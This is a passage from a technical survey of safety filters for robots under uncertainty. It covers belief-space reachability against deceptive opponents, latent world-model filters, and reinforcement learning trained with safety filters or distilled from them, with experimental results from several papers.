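Partially observable stochastic games, which don't cut off the levels, are harder still. For competing agents, their complexity can rise to $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$, a class that contains the NEXP problems that cooperative teams face. *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game* (2019) credits this result to Goldsmith and Mundhenk. Finding even a nearly optimal answer is NP-hard, according to a proof cited in *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014).

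Even storing the beliefs is a problem. A belief about a yes-or-no question is one number, but a belief about another agent's belief is a curve over the possible values of that number. A belief about such curves may need an unlimited number of parameters. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that deeper beliefs can't in general assign a probability to every belief one level down, so a computer can handle only restricted kinds of deeper beliefs.

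Researchers therefore simplify the problem by stopping at a low level of nested beliefs, representing beliefs with a limited number of samples, or searching only part of the tree of future events. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) notes that sampling and tree-search methods for interactive POMDPs had been tested only on simple games with discrete states. Vehicle planners usually simplify further by giving the other agent a fixed type and assuming that it knows the robot's goal.

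This last shortcut can produce a wrong inference from a correct observation. Suppose the robot slows down to see whether a driver will yield. The driver takes this as an offer to go first and goes. A robot that considers only the driver's type concludes that the driver never meant to yield, although the driver would have waited if the robot had kept its speed. To interpret the response correctly, the robot would have to consider what the driver believed about the robot.

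## Safety analysis that includes the agent's own beliefs

A contingency game weights another agent's possible types by their probabilities, but it checks safety only along the predicted trajectories. A worst-case filter covers every action the other agent is permitted to take, but it treats a pedestrian walking away from the road like one about to step into it. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) combines the two approaches by running the worst-case calculation on a state that includes the robot's belief.

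### Adding the belief to the state

The physical state $x$ contains positions and speeds. The joint state $z=(x,b)$ also contains the probability $b(\theta)$ of each type $\theta$. Both parts change at every step:

$$F(z,u,d)=\big(f(x,u,d),\ f_L(b,y)\big)$$

As in the ordinary Isaacs equation, $u$ is the robot's action, $d$ is the opponent's, and $f$ gives the next physical state. The robot's observation of the opponent is $y$, and $f_L$ is the robot's rule for updating its belief, such as Bayes' rule.

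The designer gives each type a set $D_\theta(x)$ of actions that an agent of that type might take. At each step, the opponent may choose any action that belongs to a type with a probability of at least $\epsilon$:

$$\hat D(z)=\bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon} D_\theta(x)$$

The belief-space Isaacs equation is then

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{d\in\hat D(z)} V\big(F(z,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

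The full version by Hu and colleagues also requires the robot to reach a target and allows for noise in the motion and the observations.

In the cart example from the reachability calculation, suppose the robot behind the cart is either weak, with a push of 0 or 1, or strong, with a push of 0, 1 or 2. An ordinary filter has to allow for a push of 2, which cancels the brakes, so it never lets the cart move. A filter that uses the agent's beliefs can ignore the push of 2 once the probability that the robot is strong falls below a threshold, here 20%. Suppose this probability starts at 30% and each type of robot chooses among its pushes with equal probability. The probability that the robot is strong falls to 22% after one push of 1 and to 16% after a second, so the filter can then release the brakes.

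A type that has fallen below the threshold can rise above it again. Suppose the probability that a driver won't yield is 10%, and the driver then holds a steady speed, which is four times as likely if they won't yield as if they will. The odds that they won't yield rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. This is above the 20% threshold, so the analysis immediately treats an unyielding driver's actions as possible again.

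The calculation accounts for such returns in advance because $F$ includes the belief update. Before the opponent can do something only an unlikely type would do, it has to act in a way that makes that type more probable. The robot can use that action as a warning, so it needs to take precautions early only where the warning would come too late.

### The inference hypothesis

Hu and colleagues prove that a robot starting from a state with $V(z)\ge 0$ can stay safe as long as their inference hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that, at every step, at least one opponent type to which the robot assigns a probability of $\epsilon$ or more could take the opponent's next action. If this holds, the robot can stay safe even when it is wrong about the opponent's type.

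Nothing physically forces the opponent to comply. A strong robot could push the cart lightly twice, push it lightly again once the brakes are off, so that the cart rolls at speed 1, and then push with a force of 2 at every step. The first hard push raises the probability of the strong type to 100%, but by then even full braking can't slow the cart before it hits the wall. The proof doesn't cover this attack because the third light push lowers the probability of the strong type to 11%, well below the threshold, before the first hard push.

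Hu says the hypothesis may fail in practice because inference can lag behind events or because the designer may choose the action sets or the threshold badly. The opponent acted outside the inferred set in 475 of 20,000 simulated road crossings, and 338 of those 475 (71%) ended unsafely. Of the other 19,525 crossings, 100 (about 0.5%) ended unsafely.

### Hiding a type and forcing it into the open

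An opponent that wants to cause a collision benefits from ambiguity about its type, because it can still act as any of several types. In the main example by Hu and colleagues, a car doesn't know whether the person crossing ahead is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 m/s but only from the car's left to its right.

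The belief update assumes that each type's speed follows a normal distribution around the middle of its range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 m/s to the right for the rider. If the two distributions have the same spread, a person moving right at 2 m/s fits both equally well, so the belief stays at 50% however long the car watches. Meanwhile, the car must prepare for both a dash at 8 m/s and a turn back to the left. Hu reports that an adversary trained by reinforcement learning learned to keep the car's belief close to even.

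The car can sometimes force the person to reveal whether they are a pedestrian or a Segway rider. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway actions for 4.4 seconds. The car then steered left, and the person moved left to block it, which a Segway rider couldn't have done. This showed that the person was a pedestrian, who could come back at no more than 2 m/s, so the car turned right and passed in front.

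The equation can produce this manoeuvre without a separate reward for information. Revealing the opponent's type rules out some of its future actions, which raises the safety value, so the maximization over $u$ favours controls that reveal the type. The calculation is therefore a form of dual control.

Game theorists have worked out when an informed player should hide what it knows. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified football game in which only the attacker knows which of two targets it wants to reach. If the defender can't tackle, the attacker moves as if it didn't know its own target until a critical time, and then heads for it. If the defender can tackle, the attacker may randomize, and it tends to conceal its target when it is equally far from both targets.

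By randomizing its moves, the attacker can choose how much each one reveals about its target. Suppose the defender considers the left and right targets equally likely. If the attacker moves left with probability 0.8 when the left target is the real one and 0.2 when it isn't, moving left raises the defender's belief in the left target from 50% to 80%, and moving right lowers it to 20%. Averaged over both moves, the belief stays at 50%.

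In that game, the defender knows the attacker's equilibrium strategy and uses it to interpret each move. The robot in the Deception Game uses a fixed update rule, which a deceiver can exploit, and relies on the safety calculation to account for this. Ghimire and colleagues object that the belief-space equation doesn't specify how the informed player should time and randomize its moves. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) computes such a strategy for an attacker that chooses randomly between shortest and longer paths to mislead a defender about its goal.

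Finding the best deception can be computationally hard. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that respond only to how often the other player has chosen each action. Against one classic learning rule, even approximating the best deceptive payoff to within a constant factor is NP-hard. These games involve no physical motion, but the result is a reason for caution about tests with a trained adversary, because the adversary may be far less harmful than the worst possible deceiver.

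### The crossing experiments

Hu and colleagues first simplified the crossing to five dimensions to solve the equation accurately on a grid. They compared four policies over 1,000 simulated runs. The best-guess policy plans only for the most probable type. The pruning policy drops types below the threshold as if they could never return. The robust policy always guards against every type.

| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
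|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Pruning | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the robust policy and almost as fast as the best-guess policy. The comparison with the pruning policy is the most informative, because it and the Deception Game policy ignore types below the same threshold. The pruning policy failed in 31 runs, and allowing for the return of discarded types eliminated these failures.

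In the last two columns, the person could also take the actions of types with a probability as low as 5%, below the policy's 20% threshold. The Deception Game policy then failed in 33 runs and pruning in 37, a difference too small to mean much. Only the robust policy had no failures.

The full crossing has 18 dimensions: seven for the car and the person, two for the probabilities of the classes, and nine for those of the person's possible destinations. This is far too many for a grid, so Hu and colleagues used the adversarial training method from ISAACS. At each training step, the simulator updated the belief and moved the adversary's action into the inferred set if it lay outside. The table gives failure rates over 1,000 runs against each kind of opponent:

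| Opponent | Best guess | Pruning | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-aware adversary, hypothesis enforced | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Belief-aware adversary, free to break it | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Person walking imperfectly to a goal | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The safe rates of 94.3% and 77.7% in Hu's later paper correspond to the 5.7% and 22.3% in the first row.

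In that row, the robust policy failed or ran out of time in 84.6% of runs, compared with 5.9% for the Deception Game policy. The robust policy's collisions are a sign of errors in learning, since an exact robust policy would never fail from a safe start. The robust policy also failed less often against the freer adversary, even though that adversary could have copied everything the restricted one did. Since Hu and colleagues trained this adversary for the belief-space game, neither row shows how the robust policy would perform against an opponent trained specifically to defeat it.

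Judging by the 36.4%, the method depends heavily on its hypothesis. An adversary trained without beliefs caused failures in only 1% of runs, so the danger comes mainly from opponents that have learned to exploit the robot's inference. Few pedestrians do that, and the Deception Game policy was the safest of the four against the simulated person walking to a goal. The hypothesis would be much harder to justify for a security robot facing a deliberate attacker.

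### A neural predictor in the loop

Many vehicles predict traffic with a neural network instead of updating a short list of types. Hu and colleagues tested this case at an intersection from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic. Their predictor, Motion Transformer, uses 1.1 seconds of history to generate 64 possible trajectories for the next eight seconds, each with a probability.

The researchers converted each trajectory into an acceleration and a steering angle. Together with the probabilities, these make up the 192 numbers that represent the belief. The physical state adds eight more, for a total of 200. The adversary could deviate from a predicted action by up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering, and the researchers ignored predictions with a probability below 5%. The method doesn't need an explicit formula for the update rule $f_L$, because training runs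 the predictor again after each step.

In the main test, the other car suddenly turned left across the robot's path. The Deception Game policy had slowed down early and passed safely. The robust policy also avoided a collision but swerved more sharply, while a planner that kept replanning around the latest prediction crashed. In two further tests, the robust policy left the road and the replanning policy crashed again. In a replay of a recorded human driver who wasn't trying to cause a collision, all three policies crossed safely.

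The adversary had learned to make small changes to its motion that caused large changes in the predictions. Frequent replanning doesn't solve this problem, because the planner still treats the latest prediction as fixed each time. But the evidence comes from a few simulated encounters at one intersection, with a target and failure conditions that the researchers set by hand. The learned policy also has no safety proof, even if the inference hypothesis holds.

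### Choosing the threshold

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero keeps every type under consideration and recovers the robust filter. A higher threshold lets the robot act on its belief sooner, but also makes it slower to notice a mistake. Suppose a type starts at 50% and each observation is four times likelier under the alternative. The type's probability falls to 20%, 5.9% and 1.5% after one, two and three observations. The robot can ignore the type after two observations with a 20% threshold, and after three with a 5% threshold. If the evidence reverses when the type is at 1.5%, the robot starts considering it again after one observation with the 5% threshold, but after two with the 20% threshold.

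The number of types limits how high the threshold can be. Nine equally likely destinations have a probability of 11% each, so a threshold of 20% would exclude them all and leave the opponent with no permitted action. Any collision would then violate the hypothesis. In the 18-dimensional crossing, the threshold was 20% for the two classes and 5% for the nine destinations.

Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference method on a large dataset. A designer could count how often people take an action that no type above the threshold would take. Hu proposes setting different thresholds in different regions, since inference may be less reliable near a crowded crossing than on an open road.

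A bad prior has a similar effect to a high threshold. In one simulated run, the car started with a 92% belief that the person wouldn't cross and gave each of the eight other destinations 1%, below the 5% threshold. The person crossed anyway, and later turned back abruptly, violating the hypothesis. The Deception Game policy recovered as the discarded destinations regained probability, and passed safely. The best-guess and pruning policies collided, and the robust policy stopped and ran out of time. But recovery isn't guaranteed. If each observation favors a destination four to one, it takes two observations to raise its probability from 1% to above 5%, and the car might not have that much time against a fast opponent.

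### Types missing from the list

The safety proof depends on the actions listed for each type, so leaving a type out of the model isn't always dangerous. Suppose a cyclist enters the crossing at 5 m/s. If the cyclist rides from the car's left to its right, the Segway type covers the motion, and the proof applies as long as the car gives that type a probability above the threshold. If the cyclist rides the other way, neither type allows 5 m/s in that direction, so the proof doesn't apply, whatever probabilities the car assigns to them.

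A designer could add a catch-all type that permits every physically possible action. The robot would then be as cautious as the robust filter until its belief in this type fell below the threshold, after which it would lose that protection.

Detecting that the list of hypothesised types is wrong would also help. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) develops a statistical test that compares an agent's actions with those a hypothesised type would produce. The test runs during the interaction and learns how large the discrepancies should be if the type is correct. The paper also shows that a wrong type can be good enough for some tasks if it resembles the true one in the relevant respects. For safety, the test is limited because it needs several observations and is correct only asymptotically, while a collision can follow from one unexpected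 action.

People may also change type. Albrecht and colleagues describe earlier experiments with human players that allowed switching between several simple behaviours. The usual belief update multiplies the likelihoods of all past actions, so a long period of consistent behaviour can make a later change hard to detect. The robot can respond faster if it gives recent actions more weight, but then a deceiver needs fewer actions to manipulate the robot's belief.

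### Uncertainty about the robot's own position

Belief-space filters can also protect a robot that doesn't know exactly where it is. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents the belief with thousands of possible states, called particles. At each moment, the filter solves a quadratic program that applies a barrier condition to a large enough share of the particles. A separate controller gathers information, for example by making the robot bump into walls to find its position. The filter and this controller can conflict, as in one test where the best measurements are available at the edge of the unsafe area.

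The guarantee weakens with time. If the robot stays safe between two measurements with probability at least $1-\delta$, it stays safe over $M$ such intervals with probability at least $(1-\delta)^M$. With five measurements per second and 99.9% safety in each interval, this bound falls to 74% after a minute. Guaranteeing 99% safety for the whole minute requires about 99.997% in each interval, which takes almost 30,000 particles.

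The proof also assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit condition for the second assumption. Its filter, tested on an underwater robot, handles an unknown and changing number of moving objects. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) takes a more cautious approach for robots whose perception errors are known only within a range. It permits an action only if it is safe with a chosen probability under every belief consistent with the robot's history.

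These methods deal with noise, which isn't timed strategically, but an opponent in the Deception Game can delay a revealing action until the resulting change in the agent's beliefs does the most harm.

### Filters inside learned world models

Some hazards, such as spilling food from a pan, are hard to describe with positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes the safety value inside a world model. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, which had 544 entries in one experiment. A classifier marks the latent states that represent failures, and reinforcement learning finds a policy that avoids them in futures simulated by the world model.

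The latent state takes the place of a belief, but nobody has chosen its hypotheses, and it may omit the one that matters. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but never failed when an infrared camera was added. Using infrared images only during training made the filter safer with an ordinary camera, but also more conservative.

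If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state, a safety filter has to treat them alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the resulting excess caution by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe examples and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to avoid the failure. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels produced the least overlap between safe and unsafe examples. The filter that used this encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

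A world model can also be confidently wrong, much like a belief that leaves out the true type. To guard against this, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats a state as unsafe if several predictors disagree about it. Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this can fail in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors were all wrong there but still agreed with each other, and the car collided.

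Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with the latent state inferred from the next image. Their filter searches a region around the next prediction for the lowest safety value, and this region is larger when recent errors are larger. In the slippery area, this made the filter intervene early enough to avoid the obstacle. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the size of the region, but not the number of collisions. The filter also can't respond to an error before observing it, so a first large error close to an obstacle could still cause a crash.

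## Training with a safety filter, then keeping or removing it

A safety filter overrides actions that a policy chose for their reward, and during training it keeps the learner out of states where it might have found a better policy. Even so, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an ideal filter does not reduce a single agent's long-run performance. Real filters aren't ideal, though, and some designers want to use the filter only during training, because running it for a whole team takes computation and communication.

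### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the agent must maximize expected reward while avoiding failure with probability 1. In the second, the agent may propose any action $a$ in state $s$, but the machine carries out the filtered action $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent receives the resulting reward and next state. The agent treats the filter as part of the environment.

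At every state in the maximal safe set, a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the machine in the set.

Take the cart that rolls towards a wall and can brake by 0, 1 or 2. With six free cells and speed 3, only full braking is safe, so the filter turns all three proposals into 2. With three free cells and speed 1, braking by 1 or 2 is safe, and the filter changes only a proposal of 0. In both states, the best result over all proposals equals the best result over the safe actions:

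$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

The two problems therefore have the same equations for their optimal values. Because of the discount factor, these equations have only one solution, so the optimal values agree in every safe state. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered problem is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here if it still explores enough, the filter doesn't change during training and every episode starts in the safe set.

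The theorem compares the learner only with policies that never fail, and a policy that crashes on rare occasions might earn more reward. The theorem also requires the filter to leave safe actions alone, which many barrier filters don't do. In the cart example, the optimizing filter brakes at speed 1 with six free cells, although the cart would be safe without braking. A learner trained with such a filter can find only the best policy that the filter allows.

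Oh and colleagues tested a simulated car on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside walls. One of their filters used model predictive shielding, which simulated 100 steps of a fallback policy to check that the car could still stop. Training with this filter produced no violations in five runs of each task. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a filter. Both filtered learners ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered one.

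On the circling task, the simulating filter sped up learning and clearly raised the reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed crashes into the walls and left more useful experience to learn from. The violation counts cover only task-policy training. Training the safety policy behind the filters took another two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task.

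### Two filtered players

In a competitive game, a policy can earn a high reward against its training opponents and still have a weakness that a new opponent finds. Exploitability measures how much such an opponent could gain:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_i)=V_i^\star-\min_{\pi_{-i}}J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here $V_i^\star$ is what player $i$ receives when both play an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, and the minimum is what it receives against the opponent that does best against its policy. In a symmetric game $V_i^\star$ is zero, so if that opponent wins 55 of 100 games, loses 44 and draws one, the policy has an exploitability of 0.11.

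Wu and colleagues extend the single-agent result to two players by proving that an equilibrium of the perfectly filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies, so its exploitability among those policies is zero. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose both robots play an equilibrium of the filtered game, but robot 1 could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter wouldn't alter any of that policy's actions, so robot 1 could make the same gain in the filtered game. The robots therefore weren't playing an equilibrium of the filtered game, which contradicts the assumption.

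For two players, an action counts as safe only if it keeps the robot in its own safe set whatever the opponent does. The theorem requires the game to start in a state that is safe for both robots, the fault rule to pick exactly one loser for each violation, and both players to use only safe policies.

A reckless opponent breaks that last condition. If it charges straight at a filtered robot, the filter moves the robot aside in time, and the opponent runs through the gap without a collision or penalty. A filtered opponent couldn't have made that charge. A reckless opponent can't make a perfectly filtered robot fail, but it might win more games than the theorem allows.

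### The touchdown game

Wu and colleagues tested the idea in their touchdown game, where two simulated four-legged robots race to each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot at fault in a safety violation loses immediately. Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against an adversary, then trains the task policy with that filter switched on. The task policy receives no description of the filter and no penalty when the filter overrides it. In about a third of the simulated games, the task policy plays against earlier policies, preferably ones it beats about half the time.

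The researchers compared S2C with four ways of training without a filter: ending an episode at a violation, subtracting a fixed penalty, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each update, and an adaptive Lagrangian penalty. They also gave each of these policies S2C's filter after training. In a tournament between all nine versions, each played 31,200 games:

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe episodes, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe episodes, with filter |
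|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every baseline safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, and the Lagrangian policy became slightly safer than S2C. But win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below S2C's. During training, the baselines' actions had always been executed as proposed. With the filter on, these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, and the frequent corrections disrupted their play. S2C's policy had learned during training which moves the filter would let it complete.

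In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out. Adding the filter reduced the win rate of three of the four baselines in this version. The win rate of the policy trained with early termination fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, compared with 77.5% for S2C.

S2C's measured exploitability in the symmetric game was 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the baselines. The tournament included unfiltered policies, and so some reckless opponents, but the figure reflects only the strongest of the nine methods. None of them trained specifically to beat S2C, so a dedicated attacker could do better, which would make the true exploitability higher than 0.11. The learned filters also do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions, and Wu and colleagues leave open how far imperfect filters can move the policies from an equilibrium.

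On a real robot, each unfiltered method and S2C played ten trials as attacker and ten as defender against a human opponent. S2C scored in seven attacks and defended successfully in seven trials, staying safe in eight attacks and nine defences. Early termination scored in five attacks and defended successfully in six trials, but ten trials per role are too few to establish the difference with any confidence. CPO violated safety in all ten attacks. In defence it stayed safe every time but never stopped the human, because it just walked across the field.

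### Many proposals, one action

S2C keeps its filter at deployment. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing one. They used a filter while training a simulated robot to cross a field of obstacles. In 1,000 new environments, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter and 38.7% without it. A robot trained without a filter, and with no safety reward beyond a collision penalty, succeeded 51.4% of the time. Training with the filter had therefore left the policy less safe on its own than ordinary training would have.

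In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to what they call action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 0.5 m/s. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s all make the robot drive at 0.5 m/s, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. This gives the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, no basis for rating 2 m/s below 0.6 m/s. That does no harm while the filter is in place, but if someone removes it, the robot drives at whatever speed it had been proposing.

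Common learning algorithms make this worse because they search for the proposal that the critic rates highest. Errors in the critic can make an unsafe proposal look best, and the filter hides the consequences. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained a team of three robots with a filter and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm of this kind. Once they removed the filter, 98% of episodes had a collision.

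Aliasing can also slow down learning when the filter stays. If the best speed is 0.4 m/s and the policy currently proposes 2 m/s, a slightly lower proposal results in the same filtered speed, so the learner gets no information about which way to move. Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and Wu do, with making it the last layer of the policy, so that training signals pass back through it. They prove that the best achievable value is the same, but in the policy version the training signal vanishes exactly in the direction that the filter corrects. In the environment version, an imperfect critic may still have a slight slope in that direction, which can help by chance.

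The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's heating. With an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, the environment version usually did better, and several runs of the policy version never converged. With an algorithm that chooses actions at random and estimates only the value of states, the two versions produce identical updates.

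The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. If the filter limits speed to 0.5 m/s and the penalty has a weight of 1, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s would lose 0.01, 0.25 and 2.25 points of reward, which trains the learner to propose lower speeds. With suitable penalties, the policy version matched or outperformed the penalized environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

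### Rewards based on the barrier condition

A penalty can also prepare a policy to work without the filter. The method of Yang and colleagues, CBF-RL, filters every action during training and adds this term to the reward:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\{\dot h+\alpha h,\,0\}+e^{-\|v-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2}-1$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the proposed velocity $v$ would change the barrier function, and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the velocity after the filter's correction. Suppose a robot is 1 m from the edge of the safe set, $\alpha$ is 1 per second and $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s. The barrier condition then allows the robot to approach the edge at up to 1 m/s, and proposals within that limit receive no penalty. A proposal of 1.2 m/s receives a penalty of about 0.35, and a proposal of 2 m/s receives about 1.98.

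The policy trained this way succeeded in 92.7% of the test environments with its filter removed. A policy trained with the extra reward but never with a filter reached 91.9%, so the reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement over 38.7%. The filter's main benefit was preventing crashes during training. Training with it also seemed to help when the researchers randomly disturbed the robot's motion, where the policy trained with the filter succeeded 91.7% of the time and the one trained without it 87.6%.

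Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with barriers for its body and its swinging foot. Running without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles when its commands would have made it hit them, and it climbed 30 cm steps. A policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on those steps. The barriers used a simplified model of the robot. The tests show that the behaviour carried over to hardware, but they don't measure how often it fails.

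In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) calculated a barrier-based reward from the joint actions of several vehicles and used no filter, even in training. At a simulated intersection, they scored policies by adding a point for each vehicle that got through, subtracting one for each collision and deducting for rough driving. The best barrier-based policy scored 8.5, compared with 7.7 for a reward based on time to collision and 4.5 for one based on distance.

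They also calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected each policy. The correction was 1.3% for the barrier-based policy, 1.9% for the time-based one and 10.0% for the distance-based one. The barrier-based reward was also much less sensitive to its settings. But the policies still had violations, and a policy can score well despite collisions if it makes enough successful crossings.

### Distilling the filter into the policy

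Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove the filter because it needs every robot's state and proposed action, and takes longer to run as the team grows. Each pair of robots has its own constraint, so a team of three has 3 pairwise constraints and a team of twenty has 190. Solving the joint problem takes 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, which is about a third of the time between control steps, and gathering the data takes extra time. A policy that each robot runs by itself takes 0.6 milliseconds and needs no messages.

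Training combines three elements:

1. The joint filter corrects every action, so the robots don't collide while they learn.
2. The learner estimates values only for the actions that the robots carried out, using a method called implicit Q-learning (IQL). It then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out better than expected. It never asks the critic to rate an untested proposal.
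3. The learner also imitates the filter in invented situations. The researchers call this step off-support safety-filter distillation.

The filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the recorded data contain few of them. A policy that only imitates past actions could make a small mistake without the filter and enter a situation it has never seen. Distillation therefore also uses invented states, in which the computer places robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other, heading towards it. A simple controller proposes an action to drive to the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to copy the result. No robot moves, so even the most dangerous examples cause no collisions. Invented states make up 40% of the distillation data, and the rest are recorded states and randomly shifted copies of them.

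### How far a distilled policy can stray

The policy won't copy the filter perfectly. Gadipudi and colleagues measure its mistakes with a residual $\nu$, the amount by which an action violates the barrier condition. For robots that control their velocity directly, this is how much too fast they approach a boundary. The barrier function then obeys

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_t)-\Delta t\,\nu(x_t)$$

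In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 3 per second and $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds, so the first factor is 0.85. Suppose a robot starts at $h=0$ and approaches 0.15 m/s too fast at every step. It can be 0.75 cm past the boundary after one step and about 1.4 cm after two. Each step shrinks the earlier errors, so the robot never gets more than $\nu/\alpha=5$ cm past the boundary. The boundary lies 7.5 cm outside each obstacle, so the robot never touches the obstacle. The same holds for any residual below $\alpha\rho$, where $\rho$ is the width of the margin. This limit is 0.225 m/s for obstacles and 0.6 m/s for pairs of robots, which have a 20 cm margin.

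The residual in any state can't exceed the distance between the policy's action and the filter's action, multiplied by $\sqrt2$ for a pair, if the filter's own action meets the condition. A low training loss therefore means small average residuals on the distillation states. To extend this to deployment, the researchers need a coverage assumption: the deployed policy visits no group of states more than $C$ times as often as the distillation data contain it. The chance of violating one constraint badly enough to collide at a given step is then at most

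$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

The bound is loose. For policies trained with five robots and local sensing, the typical residual on the distillation states was 0.05 m/s, and the measured constant for obstacles was at most 0.83, so the formula gives about 4% per step. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and adding the per-step bounds gives far more than 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the risk for a whole episode. In tests, only 0.7% of these episodes had a collision. Measuring $C$ also requires running the unfiltered policy, which a designer would first have to do in simulation.

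A robot with only its own sensors can't copy the joint filter exactly, because the filter's output depends on what the neighbour proposed. It can instead keep to an equal share of the allowance, and no pair collides if neither robot exceeds its share by 0.3 m/s or more. For robots that control their acceleration, the time between control steps adds a term to the bound. In one simulated worst case, this effect used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin, so the researchers rely on tests for those robots.

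### Tests without the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues tested teams of one and three robots with two or four obstacles, using both kinds of robot. With local sensing, there were no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes. To find out which part of the training was responsible, they removed the parts one at a time for acceleration-controlled robots. Each policy trained with three robots and four obstacles, and the last two columns show the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles:

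| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC with distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL with distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

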